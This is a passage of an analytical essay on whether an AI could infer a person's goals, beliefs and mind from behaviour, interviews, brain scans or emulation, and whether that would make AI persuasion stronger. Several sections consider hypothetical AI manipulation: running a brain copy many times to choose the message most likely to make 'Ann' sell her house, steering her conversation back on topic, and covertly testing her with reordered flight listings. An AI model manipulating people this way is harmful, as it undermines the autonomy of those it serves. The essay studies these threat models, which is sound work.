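Folk psychology supplies one such assumption, which is that people do what they think will get them what they want. But people also make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know what Ann wants can't tell which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this is. They describe a person by two things:

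- a reward function R, which gives a score to everything she might do in each situation according to how much she wants it
- a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors.

Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and tries to infer p and R from it.

The observation places no restriction on R at all. For any goals whatever, there is a planner that would lead someone with those goals to behave exactly as Ann does, if only because a planner could ignore the goals and produce her behaviour anyway. Suppose Ann spends her whole salary every month. All of these descriptions fit:

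| What Ann wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To save money | She tries to, but gives in to impulses |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that have nothing to do with wants |
| To avoid doing everything she does | She always picks what she wants least |

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description, and argue that it doesn't help here:

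1. Any pairing of goals and planner produces Ann's policy, so a program for the pairing can't be much shorter than a program for the policy.
2. The last three pairings in the table add almost nothing to the policy. "She wants to do exactly what she does" takes only a few more lines of code.
3. They are therefore about as simple as any pairing can be.
4. The sensible pairing also has to specify the strength of every bias. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
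5. So the sensible pairing is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

The first three steps amount to a proof if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The last two are an informal argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both the goals and the planner gives a description about as simple as the original. An observer guided only by simplicity therefore couldn't tell whether Ann was trying to be happy and making mistakes, or trying to be miserable and making the opposite mistakes.

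This limits how well an observer can understand Ann, but it doesn't directly limit prediction, because their observer already knows everything she would do. The limit matters to anyone who wants to act on that understanding, since an AI that pursued the wrong goals on Ann's behalf could do at least half as badly as the worst it could do. In practice, an observer also sees only part of Ann's policy and uses a theory of her goals to predict the rest. An impulsive Ann might welcome a bank account that locked her savings away, but an Ann who likes spending would probably refuse it. Her answer would favour one theory, although someone who preferred the other could keep it by assuming another quirk.

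Asking Ann what she wants helps less than it seems, because her answer is also behaviour. She might say "I wish I could save" because she means it, or because she is embarrassed about money. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can affect what people say they value.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. If simulation theorists are right about folk psychology, human observers get many of these assumptions from having human minds. An AI trained on human writing could probably reproduce them, because people write so much about each other's motives. It would also pick up people's disagreements. Armstrong and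 Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so one well-trained system might describe Ann as impulsive and another might describe her as generous, while both predict her equally well.

### When one condition changes

Bellot and colleagues remove this problem by assuming that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and that the agent pursues it competently. Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in new circumstances, because the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works.

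Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Five kinds of patient are equally common, and nobody can see which kind a patient is. The AI has correctly learned how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment 1 works | Treatment 2 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level X | No | Yes |
| 2 | Other | No | Yes |
| 3 | Other | Yes | No |
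| 4 | Level X | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Other | No | No |

Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level X. Patients of kinds 1 and 4 have that blood pressure anyway, so nothing changes for them. But nobody has seen how the treatments work for kinds 2, 3 and 5 at level X, and the AI might believe different things about them. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match the table exactly:

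| At level X, the AI believes | Treatment 1 works for | Treatment 2 works for | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Kind 4 (20%) | Kinds 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Treatment 2 |
| Model 2 | Kinds 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Kinds 1 and 4 (40%) | Treatment 1 |

The observations narrow the possible difference between the success rates the AI expects from the two treatments. With no observations, the rate for treatment 2 minus the rate for treatment 1 could be anything from −1 to 1. Here, treatment 2 must work for at least the 40% of patients in kinds 1 and 4, and treatment 1 for at least the 20% in kind 4. The difference is lowest if treatment 2 works for none of the other patients and treatment 1 works for all of them, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. It is highest in the opposite case, at 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues subtract the other way round, so they report this second limit as −0.8.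 Since the difference could be positive or negative, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. The observer compares the choice at its best with an alternative at its worst, using only beliefs that fit the observations. If the alternative is still better, a competent agent won't make the choice. If no alternative is, some set of beliefs that fits the observations would make the choice a good one. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. If the observer can rule out only one of five options, the agent is weakly but not strongly predictable.

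The prediction depends heavily on how often the new condition has already occurred. Suppose 90% of patients had level X to begin with, and among them treatment 2 always worked while treatment 1 worked half the time. Treatment 2 would then work for at least 90% of everyone taking the drug and treatment 1 for at most 55% (45% plus the unseen 10%), so the observer could safely predict treatment 2.

Watching the agent in several settings also lets the observer rule out more. But if the observer and the agent know that something about the patients will change but not how, the observer can't rule out anything, however long it has watched. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't establish from any record of an agent's decisions whether the agent considers them fair, meaning that it expects a patient would have had the same result if they had belonged to another group. That belief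 is about something that never happened, so nothing the agent does has to depend on it.

The same thing happens with people. Suppose Ann's bank statements cover twenty years, and in all that time she has had a mortgage and kept her spare money in a savings account. She may dislike risk, or she may think risk is foolish for someone with a mortgage. Both explanations fit the statements, but they lead to different predictions for what she will do after she pays off the mortgage.

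Bellot and colleagues wrote about AI systems, and their assumptions fit people poorly. They assume an agent that always takes the option it believes is best, has correctly learned what its options lead to, and has a goal the observer can measure. Relaxing these assumptions makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the medical AI's beliefs differ slightly from the true frequencies, the limits widened from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The negative half of their result therefore applies at least as strongly to people.

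However, their limits apply to what an observer can prove, and most useful predictions need much less than proof. An observer who has known many people with mortgages may have good reason to think Ann's caution is temperamental, even though her own record doesn't show it.

### Asking instead of watching

An observer who can choose the questions can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the behaviour of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals contains an accurate model of its environment, and they give a method for extracting it. As in the medical example, the researchers had AI systems in mind.

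The method makes the agent choose between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose a researcher wants to infer from a robot's behaviour how often a lever opens a door. She tells the robot to either press a green button and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or press a red button and then have it open more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. If it presses red, it is acting as though the lever works more than about 30% of the time. The researcher can vary the threshold until the robot switches buttons, which gives an estimate of the probability. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a model of the whole environment.

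If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, from 0 for no shortfall to 1 for complete failure. If P is 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible at goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. With goals of up to 201 steps, it is off by at most 0.05. Agents that can plan further ahead therefore reveal more.

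An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action reveals nothing in this way, because it can choose perfectly without knowing the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for, but the method's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

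The two results are compatible because their observers can do different things. In the medical example, the observer sees only the decisions that happen to arise and has to predict what the agent will do after a change. In the method of Richens and colleagues, the questioner can set as many goals as necessary, and the environment stays the same. Even that method might not settle the medical example. The questioner learns what the agent expects to follow from each action, but when two things happen together, this may not reveal which one the agent thinks causes the other. For example, if the agent's model says that a treatment tends to bring both blood pressure level X and recovery, it doesn't show whether the agent thinks bringing blood pressure to X by other means would help. To find out, someone has to change the blood pressure that way or present the agent with that case.

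Much less of this result carries over to people. Nobody could set Ann thousands of arbitrary goals and expect her to pursue each one as well as she can. She would get bored, might answer misleadingly, and might change in the process, like the box with two buttons. The method also recovers how the environment really works, because an agent that succeeds at long tasks must be right about it, whereas an observer of Ann also wants to know her false beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers an agent's own model if the agent acts nearly as well as possible given that model, but people often don't. If Ann takes the wrong road, she may have a false belief about where it goes, or she may have been thinking about something else.

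People can answer hypothetical questions, which gives a questioner an advantage over an observer. Asking Ann "Would you buy shares if you had paid off the mortgage?" takes a few seconds, whereas twenty years of watching her might never include that case. Her answer is only a prediction about herself and could be wrong. Still, in a study by Eyal and colleagues, five minutes of questions made couples far better at predicting each other's opinions.

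An AI can also learn much more from a good question than from a typical observation. If 1,000 explanations of Ann's behaviour are equally likely, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle identify the right one, if she answers correctly. Another month of deposits in the savings account would eliminate almost none of them, because nearly all of them predict it. A personal agent could also run small tests, such as sometimes listing a cheaper flight with a stopover first to see whether Ann is saving money or just taking the top result. The length of a record is therefore a poor guide to what an AI could learn from it. An agent that chose its questions well for a week might learn more about why Ann does things than one that silently read ten years of her mail.

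### Counting the bits

Even a skilled questioner has to rely on what Ann says and does, and people's behaviour may carry too little information for anyone to reconstruct their minds. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because the surrounding text makes most letters in English easy to guess.

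The argument compares a lifetime of this output with what a brain could store:

1. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day is awake for about 10^9 seconds in 50 years.
2. At 10 bits per second, their behaviour over that time carries about 10^10 bits, or a little over a gigabyte.
3. A human brain has at least about 10^14 synapses, the connections through which neurons influence each other.
4. Thomas Bartol and colleagues reported in 2015 that synapses in a rat's brain came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits.
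5. If human synapses are similar, they could hold about 5 × 10^14 bits, which is roughly 45,000 times as much as the behaviour.

A record of 10^10 bits is too small to distinguish between all the settings of a system that holds 5 × 10^14 bits. If the figures are right, an enormous number of differently wired brains would have behaved exactly as Ann has over 50 years, so nobody could work out her wiring from her behaviour.

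However, the 10 bits leave out much that an observer could use. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. An observer who wanted to know whether Ann was nervous might learn more from her blinking than from the text.

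The figure also varies with the activity and the method. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 39 bits per second for speech, similar across 17 languages. At that rate, Ann's lifetime total would rise only to about 4 × 10^10 bits, even if she talked throughout her waking life. But streaming high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024), so a film of her waking life would contain about 5 × 10^15 bits, roughly ten times the figure for her synapses.

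Most of that film would show furniture, or Ann walking as she always does. To match the synapses, the recording would need about 450,000 bits of new information about her brain every second. Nobody has shown that a face and body reveal anything like that much, but nobody has measured how much they do reveal, so the calculation no longer proves that the information is missing once the observer has a camera.

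A more serious objection is that the figure of 5 × 10^14 bits measures what the synapses could store, not how much of it affects what Ann does. Many differences in wiring may never matter to behaviour, just as sealed machines can differ inside and still always give the same output. A granular model has to describe the procedure Ann uses, which can be far shorter than a description of the brain that carries it out. The bandwidth argument is therefore good evidence against recovering a brain from ordinary conversation, but only weak evidence against recovering a useful model of how someone thinks.

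### Starting from people in general

An observer that already knows about people in general has even less to learn, because it only has to find out how Ann differs from others. Jiang makes a similar point about language. A short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only have to indicate which part of that background is relevant. Similarly, a small amount of Ann's behaviour could reveal a lot to an AI with a detailed model of people.

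The formal version uses Bayes' rule, which says how much a new observation should change an estimate:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the observation, called the prior, come from knowledge of people in general. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the AI knows of 1,000 equally common ways of reacting to criticism. Identifying Ann's takes about 10 bits of information. If each relevant incident answers a well-chosen yes-or-no question about her but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, it provides at most about 0.28 bits, so the AI needs at least 36 incidents. A colleague might see that many in a year. An observer with no prior would have to start with Bar-Yam's 10^60 sentences.

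This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a random fifth of an interview gave most of the benefit of the full interview. It also shows that a strong prior can predict Ann's typical responses well, including in situations where nobody has observed her, if people like her tend to react alike in them.

A strong prior can lead an AI to misjudge Ann if she is unusual. Suppose one person in 1,000 feels relieved when a friend cancels a birthday dinner, and Ann makes a remark that is 20 times as likely from someone like that. The odds that she is such a person rise from 1:999 to 20:999, so the AI should still put the chance at only about 2%. Three independent remarks of this kind would raise it to about 89%. If Ann is one of these unusual people, an AI that has heard only one remark will be wrong about her, even though treating her as typical is reasonable on that evidence. This may partly explain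 why digital twins place people too close to familiar types.

More observation doesn't help when two explanations predict the same behaviour, because the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. If 90% of people who save as Ann does are cautious by temperament and 10% are cautious because of a mortgage, an AI that has watched her save for twenty years should still put the odds at 90 to 10. If it guessed temperament for everyone who saves this way, it would be right about most of them. But its confidence about Ann would come entirely from data about other people, and watching her would not have helped it tell which explanation is true of her.

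The prior also gets private meanings only roughly right. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that a community shares, though the content of each entry differs from person to person. They cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed the others meant the same thing. When Ann says "penguin", an AI will apply a common meaning, which may not be hers.

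Ann's meanings are hard to infer from her behaviour because she may go for years without saying anything that depends on which meaning of "penguin" she has. A 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words. If each had ten equally common meanings, specifying all of Ann's would take about 140,000 bits. At 10 bits per second, that is less than four hours of behaviour, so the amount of information is not the obstacle.

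The same applies more strongly to memories and associations she has never expressed. Suppose the smell of chlorine reminds Ann of the afternoon her grandfather collapsed beside a swimming pool. She has never mentioned it, and it has never affected anything she did while anyone was watching. An AI can't infer this memory from a prior based on other people, who don't share it, or from her behaviour so far, which carries no information about it. A few years later she turns down an otherwise suitable house because it has a pool. An AI that has predicted her well for a decade may get this wrong, and unless she explains, it may conclude that she was worried about the cost. To know in advance, it would have had to ask the right question by luck or find the memory in her brain. Brain emulation is attractive partly because it could capture such memories.

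## What neural detail would add, and whether chaos rules it out

A memory that Ann has never mentioned must have left some physical trace in her brain, and a detailed enough copy of the brain would include it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. A faithful emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or find that there was none.

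### What would have to be measured

To make such a copy, researchers have to record what the neurons do in the living brain, map how they are connected, and build a computer model that fits both. The map isn't enough by itself. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how easily each neuron fires.

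Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's. They last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to detect individual nerve impulses.

Mapping the connections between neurons destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. An AI trying to persuade Ann therefore couldn't use today's methods to copy her brain first, because she would have to be dead. It would need to map her living brain in the same detail, which nobody can do.

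### Worm, fly and mouse

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. The best current simulations still reproduce only a few behaviours. One, BAAIWorm, models 136 of the neurons and makes a virtual worm crawl in a realistic zigzag. When researchers activated neurons one at a time in real worms and watched the others respond, the signals often took routes that didn't match the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence each other chemically without a direct connection.

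Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The errors shrank steadily as the team added data, so a lack of recordings explains at least part of this limit. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the 166,691 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, which is smaller than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, and correcting the software's tracing took about 44 person-years. Even so, the team could assign both ends to corrected neurons for only 40.1% of connections.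 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the final publication in September 2026, describes the fly map as the largest brain map to date.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The model gives every neuron the same properties and sets the strength of all connections with a single constant, but it correctly predicts which neurons a fly needs to start feeding. The new part was the link between brain and body, which Eon had not released, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

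Hobbyists produced many more demonstrations after the male fly's map came out, including one in which a fly plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault reports that its creator trained it on a single song and that it made little use of what the fly could see. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

Even a convincing emulation of a fly would be limited evidence about whether Ann could be emulated. Fly brains are very similar to each other, and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. An observer would study Ann's brain mostly to find out what she has learned.

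In mammals, researchers have mapped the connections between neurons in only small pieces of brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) combines recordings of about 75,000 neurons, made while a mouse watched videos, with a wiring map of the same tissue. The map covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and contains half a billion synapses. The largest piece mapped in a human is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of a human brain, and people have fully corrected the tracings of only 104 of its neurons.

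The cost of mapping is falling quickly. Recent zebrafish projects spent about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that better microscopy and AI tracing could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate was up to 17 years and more than $7 billion. Schons' figure comes to about $1.40 per neuron, or $120 billion for a human brain, though human neurons are larger and would probably cost more. He thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. The Allen Institute gives a similar forecast, but one of its scientists also worked on the report, so the two forecasts are not independent.

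### How small errors grow

Even a complete copy of Ann's brain might soon stop matching the original, because some brain activity is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference grows until it is as large as the system allows, even if the system follows exact rules. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.74 becomes 1.48 and then 0.48. Suppose the true starting number is 0.37 and an observer measures it as 0.3701.

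| Step | True number | Observer's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.3701 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.9216 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.7456 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.9296 | 0.4096 |

The error doubles at every step, and after 12 steps the forecast is useless. Measuring the first number a thousand times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for only about ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

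The Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor, here a factor of two. If errors in measuring Ann's brain doubled every half second, an observer who measured it a billion times more precisely could predict its activity only 15 seconds further ahead.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that such growth happens in nervous systems. Single neurons from animals such as sea slugs and lobsters can fire regularly or chaotically. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds, fast enough to multiply an error by a million in a fifth of a second.

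Chaos also appears in sensory systems. If a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above nine flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

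The evidence is weaker for whole brains. Each scalp electrode picks up the activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. But brains behave very abnormally during seizures, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast errors grow in a healthy brain.

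### Whether a copy that diverges is still useful

This evidence is the basis of AI Impacts' objection to rehearsing messages on an emulation:

1. In the parts of the brain that are chaotic, small uncertainties usually double in less than a second.
2. Nobody can copy a brain without some error, because even the random motion of its atoms would matter.
3. So the best possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second.
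4. So an AI couldn't find out how someone will respond to a message by trying it on the copy.

The third step is plausible for the exact activity of chaotic neurons, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. Suppose an AI wants Ann to sell her house and tests two messages on a copy of her brain, running the copy 1,000 times with each message from slightly different starting states. The copy agrees to sell in 700 runs with the first message and 400 with the second. The AI still can't be sure what Ann will do, but it can tell that the first message is more likely to persuade her. Weather forecasters estimate the chance of rain the same way, by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

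This works if the copy and the original have the same range of likely responses. The doubling rule has this property. Two runs that start close together soon produce different numbers, but from almost any starting point, about half of the numbers in a long run are above 0.5.

The copy would also keep whatever Ann's brain stores in its connections, which change much more slowly than its activity. An AI could ask the copy how it feels about swimming pools and learn about her grandfather's collapse, even if the copy's neural activity had stopped matching hers hours earlier.

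AI Impacts accepts that statistical predictions may be possible but doubts that they would always work, because the range of possible responses could be enormous and could itself change chaotically. For example, something too small to measure might determine whether Ann wakes up cheerful or irritable, and the two moods might call for different messages. This is a problem for a message written a week in advance, but less of one in a conversation, where the AI can see from Ann's first reply that she is irritable and keep only the runs in which the copy was irritable too.

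AI Impacts also thinks chaos makes it less likely that altered images could manipulate people, because nobody could predict a person's exact response. But Veerabadran and colleagues found that such images slightly bias people's choices. We would expect this if chaos makes single responses vary without removing the average effect.

People also correct small errors all the time, which keeps much of their behaviour stable. If Ann's hand starts too far to the left as she reaches for a cup, she sees this and adjusts. If she misses her bus to the dentist, she takes the next one. Two copies of her with quite different patterns of neural activity would both pick up the cup and get to the dentist.

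Chaos probably matters most when a decision is finely balanced. If Ann is torn between two jobs, a tiny difference in her brain might decide which one she takes, and the copy would choose each job about half the time. The AI couldn't predict her choice, but it would learn that she was undecided, which is when a small push is most likely to sway her.

### What recent neuroscience says about chaos in the cortex

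*Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* (2026) describes a "variability paradox" in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Single neurons fire very irregularly, yet the cortex responds consistently when an animal encounters the same stimulus again.

The most direct test for chaos would be to run the same brain twice with one tiny change, which is possible only in a model. Most claims about how chaotic the cortex is therefore depend on how realistic the models are. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024) ran a model of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, for 20 seconds, then ran it again with a tiny disturbance halfway through and measured how far the two runs drifted apart.

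In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how abruptly neurons in a model network begin to fire. When firing began gradually, many neurons contributed to the chaos most of the time. When it began abruptly, as they think it does in real cortex, the network was nearly stable for long periods, with short bursts of intense chaos. A copy of such a network might track the original well between bursts but diverge from it during them.

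The neurons' average firing rates and irregularity hardly changed between the two conditions, although the network's sensitivity to small errors changed greatly. Statistics like these can therefore be much more stable than the exact sequence of events. But the simulated networks had no memories or goals, so the result is only indirect evidence that a copy of Ann would keep her habits.

Chaos in single neurons might also average out across a large group. In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) compared ways of predicting the activity of whole brain regions, using brain scans from 700 people and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 others, all at rest. The most accurate models were linear, meaning that doubling a change always doubles its effect, and a stable linear model can't be chaotic.

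This doesn't establish that the brain regions themselves were free of chaos. Nozari and colleagues show that averaging, measurement noise and short recordings can all hide nonlinear activity. Also, averaging cancels out variation only if neurons vary independently. In the models in *Chaotic dynamics in spatially distributed neuronal networks generate population-wide shared variability* (2023), chaos makes large groups of neurons vary together, so averaging doesn't cancel out this variation.

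*Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for nonlinear activity in some data of the same kind. The study fitted a separate model to each person's scans and analysed 490 people, each scanned on two days. Many of the models had several patterns of activity that they tended to settle into or pass through slowly. These patterns were fairly consistent for the same person from one day to the next, so something individual about a brain's activity can persist even though the exact activity never repeats. But knowing the patterns in someone's resting brain is still far from knowing their values or habits.

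*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) shows how far prediction can go despite the variability. The researchers trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching videos, then adapted it to new mice. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation they thought possible given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the adapted network scored above 0.65. Networks trained only on the new mouse needed more than an hour of data to reach that score. This supports the idea that an observer with a good general model has much less to learn about each individual, at least in a part of the brain where individuals are alike.

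### Steering without forecasting

People can control some chaotic systems without being able to forecast them far ahead. Under the doubling rule, 1/3 becomes 2/3, which becomes 1/3 again. Suppose someone wants to keep a number alternating like this. Without correction, even a tiny error will double at every step until the number no longer follows the pattern. But if they can measure the number to within 0.001 and move it back after every step, it will stay within about 0.002 of where they want it. If they can correct it only every ten steps, an error of 0.001 will grow to about 1, and the number could be anywhere.

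AI Impacts says that controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that come faster than the Lyapunov time and act on the same kind of thing that the uncertainty affects. Complete control of a brain would therefore take more than one correction a second, delivered precisely to microscopic points inside it, which nobody can do by talking. Even stimulating the brain directly might not be enough. *Delayed closed-loop neurostimulation*, a 2023 computer study, tested a device that adjusts brain rhythms by responding to them, and warned that the method could become unstable if the activity were chaotic.

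A persuader, however, rarely needs that kind of control. An AI that wants Ann to keep talking about selling her house can correct the conversation without controlling her neurons. If she takes a minute to drift off the subject, a reply every twenty seconds is fast enough to bring her back. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained worked similarly, since it saw each choice before deciding how to reward the next one. But a persuader who waits months for each response can't make corrections in time and has to rely much more on forecasts.

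### What brain scans reveal now

No one can emulate Ann, but an observer might still learn something useful from scanning her brain. In *Computational limits to the legibility of the imaged human brain* (2023), Ruffle, Gray and colleagues tested how much brain scans reveal about individuals. They trained 700 models on different combinations of brain scans, blood tests and other information from 23,810 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. For yes-or-no characteristics, they averaged each model's accuracy on the yes cases and the no cases, so guessing would score 50%.

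| Characteristic | Best result | Did the best model use scans? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.7% | Yes |
| Age | Off by 2.0 years on average | Yes |
| Weight | Off by 7.0 kg on average | Yes |
| Left- or right-handed | 57.7% | Yes |
| Tends to worry | 58.8% | Yes |
| Often feels miserable | 60.5% | No |
| Feels lonely | 57.5% | No |

For 10 of the 12 psychological characteristics, the best model didn't use the scans, and adding them usually made the predictions slightly worse. The characteristics that scans reveal best are ones that anyone in the same room could judge fairly well by looking. The data on worry and loneliness came from participants' own answers, which take seconds to collect.

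Ruffle and colleagues think current scans capture too little of this information, not that the brain lacks it. They think much larger models or new kinds of measurement might do better. The people they scanned were also resting, and scans taken while people did something relevant might reveal more.

Scott Marek and colleagues explained in 2022 why many smaller studies had seemed more promising. They combined data from about 50,000 people and found that links between brain features and psychological traits are so weak that only the strongest 1% had a correlation above 0.06. A study needs about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, but the typical brain-imaging study had about 25. With so few people, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 or more, so the links that looked strong enough to publish were mostly exaggerated.

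Those studies look for differences between people. Decoding, which tries to work out what one person is thinking from changes in their brain activity, has been more successful. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three people each listen to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. They used the brain recordings to train a model for each person that predicts how their brain responds to different words. To decode a new recording, a language model generates possible sentences, and the system keeps those whose predicted responses best match the real ones. The system often recovered the gist of a story, though seldom the exact words, both when people heard the story and when they only imagined telling it.

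The decoder needed the participant's cooperation. It had to be trained on each person, because a model trained on one barely worked on another, and participants could block it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training time for a new person to about an hour by matching that person's brain responses to those of people who already had trained decoders. The need for individual training may keep shrinking, but the person still has to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention.

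Electrodes placed in the brain can pick up words more precisely. Also in 2025, researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that people with paralysis silently imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The participants had agreed to surgery and training sessions.

A decoder recovers what someone is thinking now, which is closer to Ickes's test than to predicting what Ann will do next week. It would be most valuable for thoughts she wants to hide, but she has most reason to block those. If she is willing to cooperate, researchers can also just ask her. In the study by Park and colleagues, a two-hour interview closed half the gap between guessing the most common answer and self-agreement. Those results aren't directly comparable with results from scans, because the tests used different questions. A fair comparison would give an AI interviews with a large group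 of people, then add their brain scans and measure whether its predictions improve.

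## Whether knowing the person makes AI persuasion stronger

Better predictions of Ann would help a persuader only if they made it easier to change her mind. Those who think a capable AI could read and steer a particular person expect it to become more persuasive as it learns more about her. If observing her only improves the AI's folk psychology, a rough profile should help somewhat and more detail should add little. If influence doesn't require a detailed model, even a good profile should matter less than having many arguments and many people to try them on.

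Researchers have mostly tested this by giving an AI facts about the participants in one group but not another, then comparing how much each group's views change. The facts usually amount to a short profile, so these experiments test whether a profile helps better than they test whether a detailed model of the person would.

### A large test on political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which comprised three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to persuade participants of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

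The researchers tried several kinds of personalisation. The simplest was to add the person's starting rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as the person's age, party and trust in AI. In other conversations, they gave all of this to a second model that chose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of attitude change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point.

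| Change to the persuader | Extra attitude change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
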